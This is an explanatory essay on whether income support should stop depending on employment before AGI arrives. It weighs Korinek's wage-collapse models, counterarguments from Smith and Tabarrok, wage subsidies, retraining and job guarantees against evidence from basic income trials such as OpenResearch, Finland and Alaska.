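# Should Income Support Stop Depending on Jobs Before AGI Arrives?

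## How income support depends on jobs, and why Korinek would change it

Income support is the money and services that governments provide to people whose own income falls short. The programmes that deliver it, such as social insurance, benefits and tax credits, make up the safety net. In rich countries, most of the safety net for working-age adults depends on employment. People build up entitlements to support by working, keep them by looking for work, or receive money that the government raised by taxing other people's wages.

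Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) could break this arrangement. AGI means AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as humans. If AGI and capable robots could do nearly all paid work, employers might pay very little for human labour, and a safety net built on jobs would weaken as more people needed it. Korinek wants societies to prepare to provide income that does not depend on work. Other economists expect wages to hold up, or would rather repair work-based help than replace it.

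### Three ties to a job

Income support can depend on jobs in three ways. An eligibility tie means people qualify through work they have done. A work duty means they must hold a job or look for one. A funding tie means the money comes out of wages, usually through payroll or income tax. Existing programmes combine these ties differently, and decoupling means removing one or more of them.

| Programme | Eligibility tie | Work duty | Funding tie |
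|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment insurance | Yes: claimants need enough earnings over a base period of about a year | Yes: they must be available for work and search for it | Yes: employers pay a tax on their payroll |
| Earned Income Tax Credit (a US top-up for low earners) | Yes: only people with earnings in the tax year qualify | No search rule, but no earnings means no credit | Partly: general federal revenue, much of it income tax on wages |
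| Tax-funded health care (Britain's National Health Service) | No: residence is enough | No | Partly: general taxation, including taxes on earnings |
| Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend | No: a year's residence is enough | No | No: the state pays it from a fund it built with oil revenue |

British patients need no work record to get treatment, but a large fall in wages would still shrink the budget that pays their doctors. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) stress this risk for public finance generally. Advanced economies draw most of their revenue from labour income, so AI that replaces workers could erode the tax base when the need for redistribution is greatest. Cutting a programme's ties to jobs also does not determine how much it pays. Alaska's dividend has none of the three ties, but it has rarely exceeded $2,000 a year, which is too little to live on.

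Reformers have proposed a range of instruments:

- Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no test of income and no duty to work.
- A negative income tax pays cash to people with low incomes and shrinks as they earn more, with no duty to work.
- Universal basic capital (UBC) gives everyone an ownership stake in productive assets, so that they receive part of the returns.
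- A conditional basic income requires some contribution in return, such as care, study or community work.
- A wage subsidy tops up pay or lowers the cost of hiring, and reaches people only if they work.
- Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the pay a displaced worker loses by taking a worse-paid job.
- A job guarantee is a public promise of a paid job to anyone who wants one.
- A trigger is a rule in law that starts or enlarges a payment when a measured indicator, such as unemployment, crosses a set level.

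A UBI funded by income tax would remove the eligibility tie and the work duty but keep the funding tie. UBC could remove all three if the money to buy the assets did not come from wages.

### Earlier proposals

Arguments for income without work are much older than AI. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine proposed taxing inheritances to pay everyone a lump sum at 21 and a yearly pension from 50, as compensation for the private ownership of land. *The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum that a group of academics and activists sent to President Lyndon Johnson in 1964, came closer to Korinek's reasoning. Its signatories expected computers and automatic machinery to break the link between jobs and income, and they asked for an adequate income as a right. US unemployment fell below 4 percent within two years. In 1968 more than a thousand economists signed a letter urging Congress to adopt income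 guarantees, more because of poverty than automation. Richard Nixon's Family Assistance Plan of 1969 would have guaranteed $1,600 a year to a family of four with no other income, while requiring many adults to accept work or training. The House passed versions of it in 1970 and 1971, but the Senate never did.

The World Bank has also proposed loosening the tie between social protection and employment contracts, for reasons unrelated to AGI. Its *World Development Report 2019* recommended a tax-financed minimum for everyone, with contributory insurance on top, because informal workers, the majority in many developing countries, have no contract through which to gain protection. The Bank thought fears of mass technological unemployment were exaggerated. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, objected that the plan would weaken labour regulation and employers' contributions,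 and that a modest minimum could not replace well-financed social insurance. Korinek's case for decoupling, by contrast, depends on what happens to wages.

### Korinek's argument

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) assumes that AGI will arrive within the foreseeable future and that robots able to do any physical job will follow soon after. He compares economic eras through their production functions, equations that relate output Y to technology A and a function F of the inputs.

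Before industrialisation, the equation was Y = A F(T, L), with land T and labour L. Land was scarce, and population grew until an extra worker produced only enough to live on. In the industrial age, it became Y = A F(K, L). Firms could increase capital K, such as machinery and factories, but not the number of workers, so labour became the bottleneck. Output in advanced countries rose about 20-fold, and pay rose with it.

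Under AGI, Korinek writes Y = A F(K, L + M), where M is AI computing power and robots. In the industrial equation, capital and labour are separate inputs, and more of one makes the other more valuable, as when a second lorry raises the demand for drivers. Korinek adds M to L because these machines do what workers do. An employer who needs one more unit of work can get it from either, and will pay a person no more than the equivalent machine costs. Korinek (2023) similarly concluded in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, a written statement to the US Senate, that if AI does all office work more cheaply than people, wages for cognitive work tend to fall to the AI's operating cost.

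The equation fixes the wage only relative to the cost of the machine. Pay falls if machines also become cheap and plentiful, which Korinek expects because firms can keep building them. Faster growth in A would push pay up, since better technology can raise the return to every input, including human work.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, turned this reasoning into a full model. They break work into very small tasks, rank the tasks by the computing power a machine needs to perform them, and assume that automation moves up the ranking over time. Production needs all the tasks together, so a shortage in one holds back the others. As long as the tasks that only people can do are the bottleneck, labour is scarce and wages are high. Once the automated share of tasks passes K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour, the human-only tasks cannot absorb every worker.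 Some people then do work that machines also do, and the wage for all workers drops to what a unit of capital earns.

With the paper's starting values, K = 4.6 and L = 1, wages can collapse once about 82 percent of tasks are automated, well before full automation. This threshold rises as the economy accumulates capital. The same values give a starting wage of about 1.4 and a wage of 0.5 after the collapse, a loss of nearly two-thirds.

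Korinek and Suh simulate four paths:

- In "business as usual", machines take over about 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. Output grows about 2 percent a year and wages rise alongside it.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, full automation takes 20 years. Wages grow slightly, then collapse before the last tasks go, and growth settles at 18 percent a year.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes 5 years and wages collapse after about 3.
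- In the "bout of automation", machines quickly take over a large block of tasks but a long tail remains. Wages collapse at first. As capital accumulates, labour becomes scarce again, and around year 9 wages start to recover.

In the last of these, the wage collapse is temporary, but households would still go several years on much lower pay. New income support could therefore be needed even if human work does not become permanently worthless.

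Korinek discusses income only briefly in his 2024 paper. He observes that pensions, unemployment benefits and, in many countries, health cover are tied to work, so compensating the losers from AGI would require "new mechanisms for income distribution that are independent of work". He names UBI as an example but does not specify a benefit level, eligibility rules or a timetable. He suggests that a small part of the extra output would be enough to share prosperity, and that governments will have to shift taxation from labour towards capital or new forms of value-added tax. The paper covers how eligibility and funding depend on jobs, and Korinek discusses the duty to work elsewhere. In his Senate statement, he wrote that a significant UBI would be undesirable under current conditions because the existing safety net targets help better at lower cost.

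### Does the wage premise hold?

Korinek has not treated the collapse of wages as certain. In 2023 he gave a probability of at least 10 percent to each of three futures: AGI within 5 years, AGI in 20 years, and a repeat of earlier waves of technology, in which new jobs replace old ones. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, expects the third. It argues that most workers whom AI displaces will move to new occupations, and that governments should not redesign taxes on the assumption that labour income will fall. Korinek's answer in the Senate statement is that every new job recombines existing human abilities, so machines with all those abilities could do the new jobs too. This argument is strong if AI matches people at everything, but much weaker if AI falls short in some lasting way.

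A more demanding objection grants that AI will be better at every task. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he reposted in 2026, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) appealed to comparative advantage, the principle that producers gain by specialising in what they do at the lowest opportunity cost, even if someone else does everything better. In his example, a given amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value by giving a medical appointment, while a human doctor would produce $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would waste $1,000, so the AI should do the engineering and the human doctor should give the appointment.

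Korinek replies to Smith that comparative advantage guarantees that both sides gain from trade, but does not determine the terms of trade, meaning how much people's work will buy. Horses still have a comparative advantage in something, but the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

Smith and Korinek are closer than the exchange suggests. Smith's example depends on the $2,000. If computing power became so plentiful that its next-best use was worth only $500, the AI would take the appointment as well. Smith argues that a richer society keeps finding valuable new uses for AI, which keeps its opportunity cost high. But he concedes that good human wages are possible, but not guaranteed, and that they depend on limits specific to AI, such as the supply of chips. Energy and land are not specific to AI. People need them too, and AI's owners could outbid them, so he favours some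 restriction on data centres. Korinek's M, by contrast, can grow without bound. The two disagree about how scarce computing power will stay, and comparative advantage alone cannot settle that.

In Korinek and Suh's model, the path of wages is sensitive to the assumptions. If some tasks always remain for people, wages can grow forever, provided automation does not outpace investment. At their parameter values, this means automating no more than about 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Societies could also keep wages growing, even when full automation is possible, by reserving enough jobs, such as judge or priest, for humans. An input in fixed supply, such as minerals, limits wage growth. When Korinek and Suh give such an input a 10 percent share of production, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual.

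### A smaller share of a larger economy

Workers' total income is GDP multiplied by the labour share, the part of national income that goes to pay for work. A fall in the share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that workers earn less. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok starts from a labour share of 60 percent and growth of 2 percent a year without AI. If AI raises growth to 5 percent, the share can fall to about 45 percent after ten years before workers as a group earn less than they would have without AI. At 10 percent growth, it can fall to 28 percent.

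Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, found support in figures from Korinek's own team. According to Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Korinek now heads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He and colleagues there modelled three paths for the US economy up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). In the extreme path, AI reaches roughly half of the tasks that cognitive workers did in 2025. The labour share falls from 60 to 45.2 percent, but GDP ends 32.4 percent above its path without AI, so total labour income is 0.5 percent higher.

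Within that total, a large amount of income shifts from some workers to others. Pay per worker in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) ends 11.5 percent below the no-AI path, and total pay in those occupations ends 31 percent below it. Wages in all other occupations rise by a third. Unemployment reaches 11.9 percent overall and 17.9 percent among cognitive workers, while capital income rises by 81 percent. Higher wages for electricians don't help unemployed accountants, so income support could come under severe strain even if aggregate labour income did not change.

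The near-exact cancellation also depends on the assumptions. When Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with capital that expands less readily as returns rise, the average wage ended 9.2 percent below the no-AI path. Their figures for GDP and the labour share imply that total labour income was about a sixth lower. In one of Tabarrok's own cases, with 10 percent growth and a labour share of 22.9 percent, workers as a group earn almost a fifth less than without AI, though he thinks a moderate transfer could make up the difference.

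The Anthropic model does not test Korinek's 2024 claim either. It leaves out rapid progress in robotics, stops at 2030, and comes with no probabilities. Wages outside the office rise in the model because machines do not take over physical work. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, where machines do everything, output grows 18 percent a year while wages do not grow. The labour share then shrinks as fast as the economy expands, and growth never restores what workers lost. Tabarrok makes a strong argument against inferring falling pay from a falling labour share, and it probably describes partial automation better than Korinek's 2024 equation does. It offers little reassurance about full automation, except that there would be a great deal of output to share.

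### What the US job figures show so far

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. AI may be slowing hiring without raising unemployment much. But the estimate depends heavily on the choice of trend, and higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also explain the gap. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), gives more specific evidence. Among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

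In July 2026, Anthropic economist Peter McCrory, a co-author of the 2030 scenarios, saw no significant effect of AI on the labour market as a whole (Fortune, 2026). Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June and had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people use Claude to automate. However, comparing occupations can miss people who never got into one. Korinek agrees that AI is not yet visible in the macroeconomic statistics. He told Michigan Public (2026) that even very capable AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

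If the damage does come through hiring, it will fall on people the safety net covers poorly. A laid-off analyst can usually claim unemployment insurance based on past earnings, but a graduate who can't find a first job usually has no earnings record to qualify. The Earned Income Tax Credit also pays nothing to someone without earnings. Policymakers could close this gap, which already exists, without a UBI.

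The case for going further and decoupling income support from jobs before AGI arrives rests on four premises:

1. Wages fail. AGI and robots push the market pay of a large part of the population below an acceptable living, permanently or for years.
2. Work-based help cannot fill the gap. Wage subsidies, retraining and guaranteed jobs would reach too few people or cost too much for what they achieve.
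3. Unconditional income is affordable and does acceptable harm, including to people's willingness to do the work that still needs doing.
4. Governments must build the system in advance, because one that they begin after wages collapse would arrive too late.

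## Whether wage subsidies, retraining or guaranteed jobs could do instead

Many people who expect AI to destroy a lot of jobs still want governments to keep people employed. They think governments can influence how much work AI replaces, and can pay for useful work that markets neglect. They also think most people would rather work for an income than be given one.

### The case for keeping work at the centre

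In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that developers can build AI to replace people or to make them more capable, and that business leans too far towards replacement. They propose equal taxes on labour and equipment, more public research money for tools that complement workers, and a stronger say for employees in how firms use AI. Acemoglu and two other economists have estimated that the US taxes labour at about 26 percent and software and equipment at about 5 percent. At those rates, a firm can profit from buying a machine that is slightly worse than the worker it replaces.

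Korinek and Juelfs (2022) write in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* that steering technology towards raising wages is desirable for as long as wages are an important source of income, because it reduces the need for redistribution. But a tool can complement a worker only if the two together do something better or more cheaply than the machine alone. AGI as Korinek defines it would leave few such tasks, so keeping people in work would then mean restricting the machines.

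Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, calls for a "people with purpose preference" in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* (2026), meaning that policy should openly favour human work. He would spend the proceeds of AI on "double dignity jobs", decently paid work that also gives dignity to someone else, such as caring for disabled people, school counselling and helping people leaving prison. He argues that a country with surplus workers would still have plenty for them to do. The United States has about 1.5 million professionals to support the 8 to 16 million Americans with conditions such as autism or Down syndrome, and 8 million pupils attend schools without a counsellor.

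He objects to UBI and universal basic capital because they give everyone the same amount regardless of need and use up money that could pay for this work. He estimates that recent UBI proposals would cost over $3 trillion a year. He calculates that for about $1 trillion less, the government could fund 20 million jobs at $75,000 each, a $10,000 child payment for working families with young children, and $10,000 of wage bonuses, wage insurance or training for each of 50 million people. The comparison uses UBI's gross cost, before any of it comes back in tax.

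Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, also argues that full employment gives workers the power to claim a share of productivity gains, and that a government cheque does not. Korinek and Juelfs think unconditional income gives workers the same power, because people who can afford to refuse bad jobs work less, which makes labour scarcer and forces employers to offer better pay and conditions. Both mechanisms stop working once employers no longer need workers.

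Sperling explicitly plans for unprecedented job losses in an economy where most human work remains. He concedes that no policy will be sweeping enough for people who expect AGI to soon outperform humans at most tasks.

Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, prefers to subsidise private jobs. In *The Once and Future Worker* (2018), he argues that policy should aim for a labour market in which ordinary workers can support a family, and that cash cannot substitute for it. His wage subsidy would cover half the gap between a worker's hourly pay and a target wage, and would be added to each pay packet. With a target of $15, a worker in a $9 job would receive $12 an hour.

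Pavlina Tcherneva, an economist at Bard College, wants a job guarantee instead. In *The Case for a Job Guarantee* (2020), she describes it as a buffer that takes people on when private firms lay them off and shrinks when firms hire them back. On 17 September 2026, Congresswoman Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution calling for a federal job guarantee. Every adult seeking work would have an enforceable right to a job with benefits, in fields such as care, transit and environmental protection, according to her office's *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026). The federal government would fund the programme and local communities would run it. Pay would start at $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). That is about $52,000 for a year of full-time work.

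Union leaders tend to share this outlook. The Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley (2021) listed the Service Employees International Union among supporters of an earlier version of the resolution. In the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), the Teamsters' president praised a training bill's focus on "the dignity of work."

The public seems to lean the same way. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world where robots and AI do almost all paid work. Bharat Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that they preferred a jobs guarantee to UBI. Middle-aged people split more evenly, and consistent Democratic voters leaned towards UBI. Even among young people and non-voters, fewer than 30 percent thought being free to pursue their own interests would be a good thing. Sperling cites a two-to-one majority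 in the same polling for basing aid on "some form of effort or contribution". That majority could include people who would pay a full-time carer or a volunteer as readily as an employee, so it is weaker evidence of support for guaranteed jobs than it looks. A plurality also wanted every citizen to own an equal share of robots and AI systems, which is close to the universal basic capital that Sperling rejects.

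### How well the tools work now

Wage insurance has unusually good evidence behind it. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade, normally requires training in return for extended unemployment benefits. Workers aged 50 or over can instead take a lower-paid job and receive up to half of the lost pay for up to two years. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) used records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms to compare people just above and just below the age limit. Disability insurance rules also change at 50, so they subtracted the difference in outcomes between the same age groups among workers whose petitions the government had denied.

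Eligibility for the subsidy raised the chance of being in work by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four years. It also raised earnings over those four years by more than $18,000, or about 26 percent, not counting the subsidy. Savings on unemployment benefits and extra tax revenue more than covered the cost. Nearly all of the gain came from people going back to work sooner. They were no more likely to switch industry, and their new jobs were no better.

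Wage insurance gets people into existing vacancies faster. It worked about equally well in areas of high and low unemployment, so it does not depend on a strong job market. But Hyman and colleagues warn that their cost calculation assumes a small programme. If millions of displaced office workers used the subsidy to compete for the same openings, those who found work faster could make others search longer.

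Retraining depends even more on which jobs people can move into. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares people who took federally funded training in the United States from 2012 to 2024 with similar people who sought help but received only job-search assistance. Among workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, the return to training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of this gain came from moving into occupations less exposed to AI. In an earlier abstract, quoted in a Marginal Revolution post of the same title (2025), returns were 29 percent lower for trainees who aimed at AI-intensive jobs than for those who chose more general training. That abstract also attributed the positive returns to the years when employers were shortest of staff. Because people were not randomly assigned to training, the trainees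 may also have been more motivated than the people they were matched with.

Many of the workers most exposed to AI are well placed to change jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores workers on characteristics that help people do so. Of the 34.7 million Americans in the most AI-exposed quarter of the workforce, 23.9 million score above the median. The score does not account for how many openings AI will leave.

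Economists disagree about whether the main US wage subsidy, the Earned Income Tax Credit, draws people into work. Schanzenbach and Strain (2021), in *Employment Effects of the Earned Income Tax Credit*, examined every federal expansion since 1975 and found that expansions raise employment. Kleven (2024), in *The EITC and the Extensive Margin*, ran about 500 event studies, which compare employment before and after an expansion, and the estimates clustered evenly around zero. The exception was the 1993 expansion, after which employment rose sharply among single mothers, but Kleven attributes that rise mostly to welfare reform and a strong economy. Either way, the credit raises the incomes of low-paid parents. If Kleven is right, its work condition excludes people without earnings but does little to increase employment.

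The best-known recent test of a job guarantee took place in Gramatneusiedl, an Austrian municipality that includes the former factory settlement of Marienthal. From October 2020, anyone there who had been unemployed for more than nine months could have a job, and nobody lost benefits for refusing. Participants got up to eight weeks of preparation, then took a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or did work such as childcare, gardening or carpentry in a new social enterprise (Kasy and Lehner 2022, slides for *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*).

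*Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) compared participants randomised within matched pairs, the municipality with a statistical composite of similar ones, and participants with similar people elsewhere. Participants' economic and non-economic well-being improved, but their physical health did not. Long-term unemployment fell a great deal, and the programme did not destroy other employment. An earlier version (Kasy and Lehner, 2022) found a slightly smaller fall in total unemployment. Of the four tools, this one relies least on private vacancies, because the programme can create the work itself. But finding suitable jobs for the long-term unemployed of one small municipality is much easier than for a tenth of a country's workforce.

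### The same tools when wages collapse

Suppose a person needs $30,000 a year. If the market wage is $25,000, a subsidy of $5,000 closes the gap. If the market wage is only $3,000, the subsidy must be $27,000, so nine-tenths of the worker's pay is a transfer paid on condition that the person works.

| Tool | Market wage of $25,000 | Market wage of $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full top-up to $30,000 | Pays $5,000 | Pays $27,000 |
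| Half the gap, as in Cass's subsidy, or wage insurance after a $30,000 job | Pays $2,500, total $27,500 | Pays $13,500, total $16,500 |
| Earned Income Tax Credit, single parent of two, 2025 rules | Pays about $6,800, total $31,800 | Pays $1,200, total $4,200 |
| Guaranteed job at $30,000 | Costs $5,000 more than the work would fetch | Costs $27,000 more than the work would fetch |
| Retraining | Closes the gap if the new job pays $5,000 more | Fails if other jobs also pay about $3,000 |

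The tax credit does worst because it rises with earnings up to a limit, so a very low wage earns a very small credit, though Congress could change that. Under a full top-up, an employer could cut pay to almost nothing without making the worker poorer, since the government would make up the difference. Retraining cannot solve a general collapse in wages, however much the government spends, because the gain of $3,000 a quarter that Hyman and colleagues found comes from leaving one occupation for a better-paid one.

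Guaranteed jobs pass the test more easily than they appear to in the table, because a job can be worth more than the market pays for it. A disabled adult who needs help may be unable to afford it, so the market wage understates the value of a care worker's job. Sperling's argument is strong here as long as a person is the best available carer. If a robot could do the same job for $3,000 a year, the government could buy the robot's care and give the worker $27,000 in cash. The disabled adult would get the same care, and the worker would have nearly as much money without having to work.

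People may still want a human carer. Korinek and Juelfs call jobs that survive because of this preference "nostalgic jobs". Such jobs can last only if customers can tell a human from a machine, still prefer the human when the machine does better, and have enough income to pay. A public programme could supply the money, but it could not make customers prefer a human. Sperling does think that a hug or encouragement from a real person will keep its value.

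Sperling's 20 million jobs would employ about 12 percent of the US labour force of about 170 million, roughly matching the 11.9 percent unemployment in the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios for 2030. Work-based help on that scale could plausibly be enough for such a shock, especially while electricians and nurses remain scarce. If the wages of nearly everyone collapsed, several times as many jobs would be needed, and most of the pay would be a transfer rather than payment for the work.

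### Whether to keep the work condition

Once nine-tenths of someone's pay is a transfer, what they produce cannot be the reason for making them work. Korinek and Juelfs examine other possible reasons.

In their model, a person's welfare is u(c − c₀) + v(1 − ℓ). Here c is consumption, c₀ is the minimum needed to survive, and ℓ is the share of time spent working, so 1 − ℓ is leisure. If the person has an income T from other sources that covers the minimum, working makes sense only when the wage is above

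w̄ = v′(1) / u′(T − c₀).

The numerator is the value of the first bit of leisure a person gives up to work, and the denominator is the value of an extra dollar. A richer person gains less from an extra dollar, so the wage that justifies working rises with T.

Korinek and Juelfs then imagine a planner who counts everyone's welfare equally and can decide who works. The planner gives everyone the same consumption and assigns more work to more productive people. As machines produce more, the planner phases out work, starting with the least productive people, because their leisure is worth as much to them as anyone else's but society loses less output when they take it. Welfare rules that push the least productive people into jobs do the opposite. When job satisfaction is taken into account, people who dislike their jobs stop earlier, and someone who enjoys work enough should keep doing it even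 if it produces nothing.

The planner in Korinek and Juelfs's analysis has powers that no government has. Productive people work more than others for the same consumption, so they would have good reason to hide their abilities. Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge that this part of their analysis ignores incentives. This part weakens the moral case for work conditions, but it does not show that a government could drop them while the economy still needs most people to work.

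They allow two exceptions that justify subsidizing work. Work can benefit others, through social ties or political stability. Workers may also underrate what a job does for them, as when someone drifts through lonely days and would be happier with a routine. The best subsidy equals the benefit to others plus the benefit to themselves that workers overlook.

This formula does not depend on how poor the worker is. If those two benefits were worth $4,000 a year to the person and society in the earlier illustration, it would support paying about $4,000 for working and the other $23,000 unconditionally. Making the whole $27,000 conditional on work would require much larger benefits. The benefits could also be negative, since commuters congest roads and people who compete for status make others feel worse off. Korinek and Juelfs doubt that a society could agree on the figures and suspect that in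 the long run it could find better ways than jobs to provide companionship and structure.

### Work, meaning and the harm of losing a job

Research on job loss is the best evidence that work provides more than pay. In the 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied the settlement of Marienthal after its textile factory closed. Although residents had unlimited free time, they read less, took less part in public life and lost track of their days. Korinek and Juelfs review later research and report that job loss damages workers' mental and physical health, leads to social withdrawal and family disruption, and harms their children's education. Sperling adds that men who joined the Civilian Conservation Corps, a New Deal job programme, lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives. Franklin Roosevelt chose such programmes even though his aides told him that cash relief could cost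 much less.

Retirement makes people happier on average, even though retired people don't have jobs either. They usually have a secure income and expected to stop working, and other people think they have earned the rest. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with life when they officially retired, although they were already out of work. This suggests that stigma causes a large part of the harm from unemployment. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that societies could present the end of work as a well-earned retirement, though they expect this to take perhaps a generation. The comparison may not convince a 25-year-old who has never had a job.

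Daniel Susskind, an economist who wrote *A World Without Work* (2020), doubts that most people get their sense of meaning from jobs. He sees the link between work and meaning as a product of particular societies, and notes that many jobs offer little meaning. Betsey Stevenson, a labour economist at the University of Michigan, shares the doubt, and treats losing income and losing purpose as separate problems. Korinek and Juelfs cite a Gallup finding that nearly 85 percent of employees worldwide, and 65 percent in the United States, are not engaged at work. The usual reply is that people who are bored by a job can still depend on it for routine, company and respect, and that many notice this only when they lose it.

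In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly offered Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh paid work, cash of equal value, or neither. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than cash, and 66 percent of those employed were willing to continue for a time without pay. This is good evidence that people benefit from work beyond the income. The refugees had few other ways to fill their days, so the effect might be smaller elsewhere. Their willingness to work unpaid also shows that they recognised what the job gave them, which weakens the argument for compelling people to work for their own good. The Marienthal guarantee likewise offered work without penalising refusal. A government can promise jobs to people who want them and still pay a basic income to those who don't. Korinek and Juelfs accept public support for such jobs during a transition.

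### Conditional basic income

Susskind nevertheless wants a conditional basic income, which would go to members of a community who contribute to it through work such as caring, teaching or art, whether or not that work has a market value. He worries that a society could lose its solidarity if some people supported the rest and saw nothing in return. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor and former head of Google China, proposed a "social investment stipend", a government salary for people who spend their time on care, community service or education.

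Both proposals would still work if the wage fell to $3,000, because neither needs an employer. They also resemble Sperling's "compact of contribution", which would recognise family care and serious community service as work and sometimes pay for it. Sperling defends conditions mainly on political grounds, citing Roosevelt's belief that taxpayers would support a generous system for longer if recipients were doing their part.

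The difficulty with a conditional basic income is deciding what counts as a contribution. Sperling observes that looking after a neighbour's disabled child is a job, while looking after one's own usually is not. An agency that pays for such care must set standards and check for fraud, and he acknowledges that existing US work requirements deny people help through punitive paperwork. A conditional basic income would have to apply such checks to far more people, for activities that are harder to verify than a job. If officials accept almost anything as a contribution, the payment becomes very close to a UBI, but if they are strict, people who have already lost their wages could lose this income too.

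## What unconditional payments do to work, and how they could be funded

An unconditional payment needs no agency to judge what people do with their time. But it may lead them to work less, and it goes to so many people that even a modest amount per person costs trillions of dollars.

### How recipients changed their work

| Payment | Who received it | Amount and duration | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
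| OpenResearch trial, United States | 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 | $1,000 a month for three years | Labour market participation down 4.1 points; one to two fewer hours a week |
| Basic Income Pilot Project, Germany | 107 adults aged 21 to 40 who lived alone | €1,200 a month for three years | No change in employment; about 1.3 fewer hours a week |
| Finnish trial, 2017–18 | 2,000 people on minimum unemployment benefits | €560 a month for two years, in place of the benefit | No significant change in days worked in the first year |
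| Alaska's dividend | All residents of at least a year | Usually under $2,000 a year, permanently | No change in employment; part-time work up 1.8 points |

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, helped fund the American trial, which ran in Illinois and Texas from late 2020. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared the recipients with 2,000 similar people who got $50 a month. The larger payment raised household income by about 40 percent. Recipients and their partners cut their hours by about the same amount. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents.

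Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. Their jobs did not improve, and the data rule out even small gains, though supporters of basic income often expect cash to let people hold out for a better job. Recipients' well-being rose in the first year, then returned to the level of the comparison group.

The German and American trials may not disagree, although the German result looks more favourable. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no change in employment. With only 107 recipients, the German trial could rule out only effects larger than about 5 percentage points, so a fall as large as the American one would fit its data. The drop in working hours was within the American range. About 3 percent of recipients moved to part-time work, and a similar share took up training or education. The state lost about €90 a month per recipient in taxes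 and contributions, or 7.5 percent of the payment, though the true loss could be zero.

Finland instead tested a payment that replaced an unemployment benefit of the same size, so recipients were no richer until they found work. They could keep the payment once they had a job, and they no longer had to search for one. *Removing welfare traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2022) reports that the change cut the share of full-time pay lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits by 23 percentage points. Days in work still barely changed in the first year. Employment grew slightly faster among recipients in the second year, but the American Economic Association notes that a 2018 reform of unemployment benefits may explain the difference. The trial provides little evidence about how people respond to extra money. It is better evidence on the duty to look for work, because dropping that duty did not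 reduce employment.

Alaska's dividend is the only permanent payment of the four. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu's 2022 study, which Bernhard and colleagues cite, found that it had no effect on employment, but another study found that Alaskans worked less. The dividend also raises spending in local shops, which may create jobs and hide some of the reduction in work.

Reviews of the many smaller American pilots conflict on whether the payments raise or lower employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a paper from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, found that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised pilots, but fell by 3.2 points in the four with at least 500 recipients. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), from the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income,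 concludes that cash strengthens employment. It draws on more than 40 pilots, some without random assignment, and on first-hand accounts from participants.

Of the 30 pilots Corinth and Mayhew examined, the large ones deserve more weight. Half of the 30 had 151 recipients or fewer, and their results ranged from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 17, a spread that chance could easily produce. Comparing recipients only with their own past is even less reliable, because employment can change without the payments. In Finland, it rose from 8 to 18 percent in a year in the comparison group, which received no basic income. The average for the large pilots is still imprecise, though. The largest, in Los Angeles, lost track of 55 percent of its participants, and one of the four large pilots found no effect. The OpenResearch trial kept more than 95 percent of its participants in the surveys and also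 used government earnings records, so it is probably the best single guide to the effects of $1,000 a month.

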